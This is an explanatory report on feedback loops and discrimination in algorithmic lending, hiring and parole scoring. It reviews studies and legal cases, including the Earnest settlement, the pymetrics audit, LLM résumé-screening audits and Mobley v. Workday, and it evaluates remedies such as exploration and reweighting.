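Lenders that rely on algorithms may still treat borrowers better than loan officers do. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared the interest rates paid by Black and Latino borrowers with those paid by other borrowers who posed the same credit risk. They measured that risk by the prices that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee many US mortgages, charge for taking on the risk of default. If that price is the same for two borrowers, a lender can't cite default risk to justify charging one of them more.

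Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates, which together cost them more than $450 million a year. Fintech lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had disparities similar to those of other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They had smaller disparities than other lenders on mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration insured between 2009 and 2015, and on its refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019.

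The 2019 version of the paper was more favourable to algorithms. It estimated that minority borrowers paid an extra 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home and 3.6 on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is $158 a year. It also found that fintech algorithms discriminated 40 per cent less than face-to-face lenders. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a difference of 5.3 basis points for fintech home-purchase loans. The 2022 results support the narrower claim that fintech lenders had smaller disparities on some types of loan.

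*Fintech Lenders Discriminate Less*, published by the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, quotes an early finding from the same research that fintech lenders did not discriminate in deciding whom to accept or reject. An algorithm can be fair in its approvals and still charge some groups more, for example by raising rates where borrowers have few other lenders.

### When a higher rate causes default

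Higher interest rates could also make a group look riskier in later data through the outcome loop. The more defaults the extra cost causes, the riskier the group would look.

The most useful causal estimate comes from a credit card trial in Mexico, described in *The Difficulties of Financial Inclusion via Large Banks* (Castellanos et al., 2019). A bank randomly assigned 162,000 cardholders to annual interest rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 per cent for 26 months. Because they already had the card, the higher rates could not distort the results by attracting riskier applicants.

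About 19 per cent of borrowers defaulted during the trial. Cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points reduced the default rate by 2.5 percentage points. The cut had no effect on default among the newest borrowers, who usually have the least credit history. Losing a job affected default seven times as much as the rate cut did.

A rough calculation shows how weak the loop would be at that rate. Suppose a lender adds one point of interest for every point of default it predicts. If it overestimates a group's default rate by 10 points, it charges 10 points too much, which causes about 0.8 points of extra default:

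10 × 2.5/30 ≈ 0.8

After retraining on these outcomes, the lender's estimate would be only 0.8 points too high, so k is about 0.08 and the error fades quickly. For the error to persist, the lender would have to add 12 points of interest for each point of predicted default. By the same calculation, an extra 7.9 basis points on a mortgage would raise default by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Mortgage borrowers may respond differently from Mexican cardholders, but interest rates would need to have a far stronger effect on default for price differences of that size to drive a feedback loop.

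The response to a rate change may also depend on the borrower's situation. Aydın (2024), in *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*, studied a randomised trial of debt relief. Cutting the interest rate affected missed payments the most, although it reduced borrowers' payments less than the other kinds of relief did. Borrowers also responded to payments due in the future, even when a lack of cash could not explain their response. A high rate can therefore cause default by making a debt seem less worth repaying, as well as by making it unaffordable.

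### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, Massachusetts announced that the student lender Earnest Operations would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its AI models, as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out the allegations and the terms. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of law, and said it was settling to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. Because of the settlement, no court has ruled on the state's claims.

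Earnest's models scored applicants to recommend whether to approve them and at what interest rate. Until September 2017, the model for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often borrowers from a college default. The state alleged that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant who repaid her own debts barely improved the rate, because it covered everyone who had borrowed to attend her college.

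Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused non-citizens without permanent residence (a green card), before assessing whether they could repay. This is an extreme case of selective labels, because none of these applicants received loans, so there were no repayments that could show the rule was wrong.

The state's allegation closest to a feedback loop is that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, which it began offering in 2019, at least in part to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, staff could override its refinancing models' recommendations, and no written policy said when they should. They could, for example, offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results. A model that learned from those decisions could preserve the staff's preferences, and perhaps the influence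 of the Cohort Default Rate, after the company had changed its rules. The settlement gives no approval rates by race for either model, so it doesn't show whether any gap persisted or grew.

The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects across groups and had given some refused applicants the wrong reasons. Staff chose reasons from a menu that sometimes left out educational factors that had lowered the applicant's score, so they picked another reason. An applicant who receives a false reason has little chance of challenging the real one, which makes errors harder to discover.

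Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and college rankings, and to end the immigration rule if it was still in use. New models must not reproduce that rule. The company must test its lending models for discrimination every year, use models whose decisions it can explain, and report regularly to the state. It must also record each model's training data, settings and dates of use. For each applicant, it must record the information the model used, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and any loan's repayment history.

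### Which links the records show

Loan records and trials provide direct evidence for some links in these loops, while others remain estimates or inferences.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Thin files make scores less accurate | Observed in US credit records |
| Less accurate scores lead to more refusals of minority applicants | Estimated with a model of mortgage lending |
| Refusals keep files thin | Inferred |
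| Higher interest rates cause default | Measured in a randomised trial, with no effect among the newest borrowers |
| Defaults caused by high rates raise later risk scores | Inferred |
| A new model copies a lender's old decisions | Alleged by Massachusetts and denied by Earnest |

Blattner and Nelson suggest that thin files may have a long-run effect they call "credit score hysteresis", in which an early disadvantage lasts because of the records it leaves behind. They did not follow people from a first refusal to later scores and applications. Their data also suggest a limit to the effect, since most people who failed to get a mortgage still had other credit that could add to their files.

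None of these studies follows one lender through several retrainings, so none can show whether a lending model's bias persists or grows. Earnest must now keep records that link each version of a model to its decisions and the repayments that followed, and researchers could use them for such a study. The records would not include outcomes for refused applicants, but researchers could look for those people's other debts in credit bureau data, as Blattner and Nelson did. The attorney general can request Earnest's data to check compliance, but the settlement doesn't require the company to publish them.

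## Hiring algorithms in use

Employers have no equivalent of a credit bureau to show them how rejected candidates did elsewhere. They usually train hiring models on people they hired, so the make-up of the current workforce can influence whom they hire next.

### Past employees as the measure of merit

In 2014 Amazon began building a program that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program had been trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers removed these effects but couldn't be sure there were no others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at the program's recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone, while Amazon said its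 recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. The episode shows a program learning bias from old records, but it isn't evidence of a feedback loop, because nobody has reported that Amazon retrained the program on people it had helped to select.

The best evidence on hiring algorithms in use comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

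On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because a typical position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all. The researchers had no data on whom employers hired, but experiments suggest that people who screen candidates mostly follow the recommendations they see.

Each model learned to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the employer, from random profiles in pymetrics's database. The training label therefore recorded whether someone worked for the employer, which is a poor proxy for whether they would do the job well. Some of the differences between the two groups may only reflect whom earlier managers liked to hire.

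Suppose that bold and cautious players would do a job equally well, but 40 of the 50 employees are bold because a former manager preferred bold people. Half the people in the database are bold. If the model gives the two sets equal weight, the score for a bold player is

0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62

and the score for a cautious player is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model recommends every bold player and no cautious ones. If the employer hired 50 of the people it recommended and used them to train the next model, the share of bold players among the positive examples would rise from 80 to 100 per cent. A racial group in which cautious play was more common would get fewer recommendations, even though the job doesn't require boldness.

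In this invented case the loop amplifies the manager's preference. The real models used many measurements, and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each one. Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities and correlated rejections, but their study can't show whether either grew over time because it did not compare successive models for the same job.

### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, looks for adverse impact by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the impact ratio, and the four-fifths rule sets its threshold at 0.8. Because a small number of applicants can produce a low ratio by chance, Bommasani and colleagues also required the gap to be statistically significant, using the test statistic

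z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the group with the highest selection rate, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the other group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 5 per cent of the time.

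Suppose an employer selects 120 of 200 white applicants and 23 of 50 Black applicants. The rates are 60 and 46 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.77, below four fifths. But z is only 1.79, so the employer passes. With the same rates and twice as many applicants, z would be 2.53 and the employer would fail.

Among applicants who gave their race, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from white applicants and 52.5 per cent of those from Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, and an earlier analysis by the company's researchers had also found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. However, US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and combined figures can hide disparities in individual jobs.

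| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 70 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 1.00 (highest group) |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.88 |

The combined figures pass, but Black applicants for job 1 face a large and statistically significant disadvantage. A different employer's model slightly favours Black applicants for job 2, which does not help those applying for job 1.

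Bommasani and colleagues had enough data to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and 136 failed. Because some positions will fail by chance across hundreds of tests, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises the standard of evidence so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5 per cent of failures. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6 per cent) still showed adverse impact. The share was 16.7 per cent for computing and mathematical jobs and 3.1 per cent for sales jobs.

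Positions that showed adverse impact against Black applicants drew a disproportionate share of applications, receiving 25.9 per cent of all those from Black applicants, or about 40,000. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more of those applications would have advanced. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions showed adverse impact, and these positions received 14.7 per cent of all applications from Asian applicants. Adverse impact by gender was much less common, with 17 positions showing it against women and one against men.

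Why the disparities remained after pymetrics tried to remove them is unclear. In a company-funded study, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation is that applicants for a particular job differed from the people in the data pymetrics used for its adjustments. Kallus and Zhou proved that such a difference can undo a fairness correction. Bommasani and colleagues could not test this explanation because they could not see how pymetrics had developed the models.

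Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. An employer can defend a hiring test by showing that it serves a business need, unless a less discriminatory method would serve that need equally well. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of job performance, so they could not tell whether the games identified good workers. About 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race, and many positions had too few who did to check for adverse impact, so the researchers expect that they missed some.

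The study doesn't establish whether the employers would have discriminated less without pymetrics. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and estimated that employers discriminated against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. This is close to the pymetrics figure but measures something different, because the fictitious applicants differed only in ways that the researchers controlled, while real people played pymetrics's games and may have differed in many ways.

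### Rejection from every job

The testing company pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days and applied them to any other pymetrics job she sought in that time. Most employers had their own models, but 42 models served more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one of these was also rejected if she applied to another employer that used it.

Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 per cent from all four. If each model had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent (0.418⁴). Among people who applied to ten, the models rejected 4 per cent from all ten, compared with fewer than 2 in 10,000 by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and also found that far more people were rejected from every position they applied to than independent decisions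 would produce. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and about 20 of them were rejected from all ten, so that result rests on a small group. More than four fifths of applicants applied to just one position.

Correlated rejections can also occur without a shared algorithm. Suppose half of all applicants are well suited to a type of work and have a 20 per cent chance of rejection from each job, while the others have a 60 per cent chance. Even if four employers decide separately, 6.6 per cent of applicants will get four rejections. Someone who knew only the average rejection rate of 40 per cent would expect 2.6 per cent, and might wrongly blame the difference on a shared algorithm.

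Bommasani and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a shared vendor from differences in applicants' quality by comparing their pymetrics results with those of Kline and colleagues. Kline and colleagues' fictitious applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if employers decided independently. But their résumés were designed to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that make real rejections correlate. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the correlation in the pymetrics data comes from employers sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. A stronger test would follow the same real applicants through jobs that used pymetrics and similar jobs that did not.

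The researchers could rerun the models to see what would have happened if people had applied for other jobs, so they ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models, so none of them would have been rejected for every job on the platform. The researchers then limited each person to the kinds of jobs that people with overlapping applications had sought. To reduce the chance of total rejection below one in a thousand, an applicant needed to apply for 25 jobs, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only got an application to a recruiter.

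### Does a shared algorithm shut people out?

An algorithmic monoculture is a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Critics fear that it will exclude some people from work altogether. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this fear is mostly misplaced.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will be left without one, whether the employers share an algorithm or each use their own. Even with a shared algorithm, rejection by one employer doesn't imply rejection by all, because the runner-up for the first job may be the top remaining candidate for the second. Bommasani and colleagues count how many people get past the first screening, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing it has little value for someone who never gets a job.

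A shared algorithm could leave the same people without work year after year, but Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms could do this too. Suppose two firms each hire one person from three candidates. Firm 1 ranks them Ann, Ben, Cal and firm 2 ranks them Cal, Ben, Ann, so they hire Ann and Cal. The next year both firms reverse their rankings but hire the same two people. Neither firm ever hires Ben, who is second on every list. If both firms had used firm 1's ranking each year, they would have hired Ann and Ben in the first year and Cal and Ben in the second.

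The argument about the number of jobs is convincing for total unemployment, but it doesn't settle who is unemployed or for how long. On that question, Hedden and Raghavan assume that a decent algorithm will respond to changes such as recent job performance or new qualifications. The pymetrics models used game results that stayed fixed for 330 days, so applicants could not improve them between applications. This is close to the strict monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan dismiss as a caricature.

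Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information from sharing one algorithm more seriously. Several algorithms with different errors can together identify good candidates better than one algorithm can, although employers could in principle combine them into a single shared algorithm. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged many estimates picked the best workers. Separate algorithms were close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining algorithms would always be practical, because someone would have to collect all the data that employers now collect separately.

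They find the objection about exploration most compelling. If the first few recruiters ignore a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it and never collect the data that would show she was good. Separate systems make different early mistakes, so one of them may keep showing her profile. In another set of simulations, a system with shared information was more likely to misjudge which of two options was better than several systems that learned separately. This is the selective labels problem across a whole market, and it is a better reason to worry about feedback than the number of rejections.

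### Language models that read résumés

Employers increasingly use large language models to screen résumés. Researchers can test these models by giving them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, a method economists have long used to test human recruiters.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications for real job adverts, asking whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) recommended interviews for candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names, and for men 1.9 points more often than for women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and most of those tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini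 (March 2026) showed no significant gap in either test.

These results are evidence that bias against Black applicants need not grow with each generation of models. They don't rule out a feedback loop, because changes in training may have outweighed it. The apparent reversal also depends heavily on one old model, the only one from 2023 in the study.

Other audits have reached different conclusions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which several models gave lower scores to names associated with Black men and higher scores to those associated with women. It advises caution about such findings because a model's answers can change with the wording of the instructions and, when it compares two candidates, with the order in which they appear. A recent audit found that the effects of order and ties between candidates were about as large as the demographic effects being measured.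 Gao and colleagues avoided order effects by presenting candidates one at a time, but they used a single set of instructions, so a gap of one or two points might not appear with another employer's wording.

Models from different companies can also reject the same applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked models from ten developers to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after it.

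Much of this agreement probably reflects better judgment, since post-training also made the models' choices depend more on skills and experience. But post-training made the models 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. Afterwards, the share of applicants rejected by every model ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across groups defined by race, gender and age, and age accounted for most of the difference. Bone and colleagues tested fairly small models with public weights, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

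Applicants also use language models to write their résumés, which creates a different kind of bias. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Most of the models tended to choose their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The models were less consistent when choosing between their own version and another model's.

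In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If a self-written résumé had a 20 per cent chance of being shortlisted, one written with the employer's model would have a 25 to 32 per cent chance. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent.

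Xu and colleagues suggest that this advantage could lead to lock-in, with more and more applicants adopting the style that the dominant models favour. Pagan and colleagues would call this an adversarial feature loop, because the résumés would change without the applicants becoming better at the job. The advantage from using a particular model would shrink as more applicants used it, but the disadvantage for people who write their own résumés might last. Lock-in remains a conjecture, because Xu and colleagues tested only one round of screening, with models from around 2024.

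### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over hiring algorithms is against Workday, whose software many employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and others because of race, age and disability. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Workday denies the claims.

An early question was whether discrimination law covers a software supplier that doesn't employ the applicants. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, since they had plausibly given it some of their usual work of rejecting and advancing candidates. A supplier may therefore be liable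 for a tool that many employers share.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar, and the court did not decide whether discrimination had occurred. Hoff's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law proceed in June 2026. According to The American Bazaar, she rejected Workday's argument that the state's law doesn't protect people outside California who apply for jobs elsewhere.

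The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, which Workday says could include millions of people. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to refuse and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of those 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

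Workday also argues that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. That comparison shows little without rejection rates. If employers with the feature rejected 98 per cent of older applicants and the others rejected 95 per cent, nearly everyone in both groups would report a rejection, yet the feature would have cut an older applicant's chance of progressing by more than half. Workday's records could help settle this if they show which features each employer used and when. The plaintiffs would also need applicants' ages, which the company says are missing from the data it handed over.

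### From a conviction to a risk score

Decisions about parole and jobs could reinforce each other. A conviction makes it harder to find work, and some parole scores, including Louisiana's TIGER, count a poor work history as a sign of risk. If someone with a conviction goes to prison again, his score may delay his release, and he will have an even longer gap in employment when he leaves.

In 2001 the sociologist Devah Pager measured the first link directly by sending pairs of young men with similar qualifications to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. One man in each pair claimed a drug conviction. Among white applicants, 34 per cent of those without a record and 17 per cent of those with one got a callback. Among Black applicants, the figures were 14 and 5 per cent. Because Pager assigned the records herself, the claimed conviction must have caused most of the difference within each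 pair.

Her study tested human employers, and it is unknown whether hiring algorithms have the same effect. The pymetrics data include no criminal records, and the language-model audits described above varied names, ages or authorship instead. A program that marked applicants down for gaps in employment would penalise time in prison even if it had no data on convictions.

Under Louisiana's rules, work history affects parole, but nobody appears to have measured how many people miss the low-risk cut-off because they couldn't find work after a conviction. The last link in the feedback loop, from a longer prison term to worse job prospects, is plausible but also unmeasured for people TIGER has kept in prison.

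Even if every link is real, the whole chain may have a small effect. Suppose a conviction leaves an extra 20 of every 100 people without steady work, and this pushes one in ten of those 20 above the low-risk cut-off if they later return to prison. Then only 2 in 100 would lose the chance of parole in this way. The conviction would also raise their scores directly, because risk scores count criminal history. A researcher would have to separate the two effects before attributing any part of a higher score to the job market.

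## Which checks work

To work, a check on a feedback loop has to change the step that carries an error into later decisions. If a lender has stopped lending to a group, it needs repayment records from that group. If a prisoner has a misleading parole violation on file, someone has to be able to correct or discount it. Most tests of these checks use simulations or old records, so there is little evidence of how the checks perform over several rounds of real decisions.

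### Lending to people the model would refuse

The imaginary lender stopped lending to group B because only 14 of its 20 borrowers from the group, or 70 per cent, had repaid, and it required 75 per cent. In fact, 80 per cent of the group would repay. Suppose the lender now lends to 100 applicants from group B whom it would normally refuse. About 80 repay, so the group's record rises to 94 out of 120, or 78 per cent, and the lender starts lending to the group again.

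If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 3, the test earns 80 − 60 = 20 units. If the true repayment rate had been 70 per cent, it would have lost 90 − 70 = 20 units.

The lender pays for a failed test once but profits from a successful one for as long as people keep applying. Suppose another 800 people from group B will apply later. If the group's true repayment rate is 80 per cent, the test and the later loans earn 180 units in total. If it is 70 per cent, the lender loses 20 units on the test and stops. The test therefore breaks even on average if the chance that the true rate is 80 per cent is one in ten.

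A test of this size can still give the wrong result. If the true repayment rate is 80 per cent, there is a 13 per cent chance that too few of the 100 borrowers will repay to bring the record up to 75 per cent. The test also harms some borrowers, since those who default damage their credit files.

### An exploring algorithm for job interviews

The best evidence on exploration in hiring comes from Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*. They used 88,666 applications submitted to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

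The researchers trained two algorithms to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. One used ordinary learning and picked the applicants with the best predicted chances. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty term is larger for applicants who differ from those in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20 per cent with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 15 per cent with 5 points. Their scores are 23.9 and 24.8, so the algorithm selects the second for an interview. As it gets data on more applicants like her, their uncertainty term shrinks, and their scores come to depend on their predicted chances alone.

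Li and colleagues trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among later applicants and retrained them after every 100.

| | Recruiters | Ordinary learning | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those chosen who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

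Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. Compared with the recruiters' choices, ordinary learning more than halved their share of interviews, although the company would have hired a far larger proportion of the people selected. Exploration raised both their share of interviews and the hiring rate above the recruiters' levels. Its estimated hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary learning, which may be a short-term effect of trying unfamiliar candidates. Exploration increased the share of Black and Hispanic people chosen even without information on applicants' race, ethnicity or gender.

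The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Two checks support them. Among people who did have interviews, the company hired 16 to 20 per cent of those whom only the exploring algorithm favoured, compared with 4 to 6 per cent of those whom only a model of the recruiters' choices favoured. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting strengths that the data left out.

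But this test replayed old applications, and no employer used the algorithm to choose people. Li and colleagues could update each algorithm only with people whom both it and the recruiters had chosen. If an algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. Its estimates for theatre graduates would therefore stay uncertain for longer than in real use, and it might keep choosing more of them. The algorithms were also trained to predict the company's own hiring decisions, so if interviewers were prejudiced, exploration would make them reproduce that prejudice more accurately.

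Exploration should be more valuable when applicants' quality changes. Li and colleagues simulated such changes in an extension of their study and found that exploring algorithms learned about them more effectively.

### Decisions with an element of chance

A lender can also explore by giving everyone below its cut-off a small chance of a loan. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proved that some systems with fixed cut-offs never find the best rule without such a step. The proof covers learning methods that change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data. If a bank's cut-off is too strict and all its borrowers repay, the bank sees no mistakes and has no reason to lower the cut-off.

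More data from the same kind of borrower doesn't help. In a simulation with American credit scores, a bank needed 70 per cent of its loans to be repaid. When it gathered its first data with a cut-off score of 650 or higher, the lending rule it learned was essentially useless, however many records it had.

In a simulation using the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, Kilbertus and colleagues compared fixed cut-offs with partly random rules, counting the absence of a new arrest as success. Fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds the partly random rules had the higher total benefit, even including the losses from their early experiments. They also kept release rates more equal between white defendants and others. But the researchers treated recorded arrests as the truth, so the test can't show whether the method would overcome biased policing.

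Using chance in bail or parole decisions raises an ethical objection that mostly doesn't apply to lending. A bank risks its own money, while a parole board that releases a high-risk prisoner as an experiment puts other people at risk without their consent. Two prisoners with identical records could also spend different lengths of time in prison because of a random number. Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by a coin flip, and say criminal justice needs a wider debate about the ethics of random decisions.

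The argument for some randomness is that a system without it also makes mistakes, keeping people in prison who would not have reoffended. A rule can limit the unfairness by using chance only to release people, so that no one the model classifies as safe stays in prison because of bad luck. Kilbertus and colleagues test a rule of this form, which always accepts people above the cut-off and sometimes accepts those below it. The random assignment of cases to bail judges and parole panels already provides some of the missing outcomes without a lottery.

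### Weighting the people who were accepted

Exploration produces a lopsided sample, because the lender still accepts far more people above its cut-off than below it. To correct for this, an analyst divides each person's outcome by the probability of observing it:

weight = 1/(probability of acceptance)

If a lender accepts one in ten low scorers at random, each accepted applicant counts ten times. The policing filter uses the same principle.

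If the probability of acceptance is zero for a group of applicants, the formula divides by zero, and the lender has no repayment records for them to reweight. Very small probabilities make the estimate unreliable. A lender that accepted one of 1,000 low scorers would estimate the repayment rate for all of them from a single borrower, and the result would be either zero or 100 per cent.

A lender that chooses people at random avoids the main weaknesses of reweighting ordinary records. It knows each person's chance of being chosen because it set that chance, and the selection doesn't depend on information missing from the file. Li and colleagues had to rely on existing records, so they checked that everyone their algorithms chose had some estimated chance of being interviewed by the recruiters. Reweighting is therefore most reliable when combined with exploration. Reweighting doesn't correct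 a wrong label, such as an arrest record that depends on where police patrol.

### Simulating a system before using it

Some loops are too slow or too harmful to study by trial and error. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets developers simulate a system before putting it into use. The developer specifies the possible designs, a measure of fairness and a model of how people's circumstances change in response to decisions. The program runs each combination many times, then uses a regression to find which choices and assumptions most affect the result.

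In a lending example with 768 combinations, the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants grew by an average of about 3 percentage points over a run. The choice between maximising profit and requiring equal opportunity explained 77 per cent of the variation in how much the gap grew. In a policing example, the amount of crime police discovered outside the predicted hot spots had the most influence, explaining 69 per cent of the variation. A police department could use that result to decide what to measure first.

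She and her colleagues conclude that maximising profit is fairer in the long run in their lending example. They base this on the largest increase in the gap since the start, which captures amplification but ignores how much of the original gap persists. Suppose the gap rises from 30 points to 31 under one policy and from 10 to 15 under another. The first policy has the smaller increase, but its final gap is still twice as large. A developer should look at both the increase and the final gap before choosing a policy.

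The simulation's results also depend on how it assumes people respond to decisions. She and her colleagues did not test its predictions against real outcomes. They note that the results agree with earlier models of lending by Liu, Dean and colleagues and of policing by Ensign and colleagues, but they based their assumptions on the same studies, so the agreement is weak support. They recommend monitoring a system once it is in use and updating the simulation when people respond differently than expected. Without these steps, a bank can use simulation to help find a dangerous design, but not to establish that a design is safe.

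### Guarantees about later effects

A bank may have records of what happened to earlier applicants even if it can't model why. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces ELF, a method that uses such records to limit the chance of adopting a harmful model. The records must include a later outcome, such as each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision. Refused applicants also have savings, so selective labels need not affect this outcome, but the method still needs a repayment label for everyone in the data.

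ELF uses part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test it. The test reweights past outcomes by how much more or less likely the new model is to make the same decision than the old model was. ELF accepts the new model only if a conservative bound on the resulting estimate meets the required level.

Suppose people in group B saved an average of 10 per cent of their income under the old model, and the test predicts 10.4 per cent under the new one, with a standard error of 0.2 points. If the bank will tolerate a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, it subtracts about 1.28 standard errors from the prediction. That leaves 10.1 per cent, which is above the old average, so the bank accepts the new model. If the standard error were 0.4 points, the cautious estimate would be 9.9 per cent, and ELF would return no solution.

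Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care, using it to predict who would have a full-time job. Over 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that made the average later outcome worse for either Black or white people. Methods designed to meet criteria such as equal opportunity consistently failed to protect both groups. ELF needed more data than some of these methods, and returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records. With about 4,100 records, it returned one in 91 per cent of trials.

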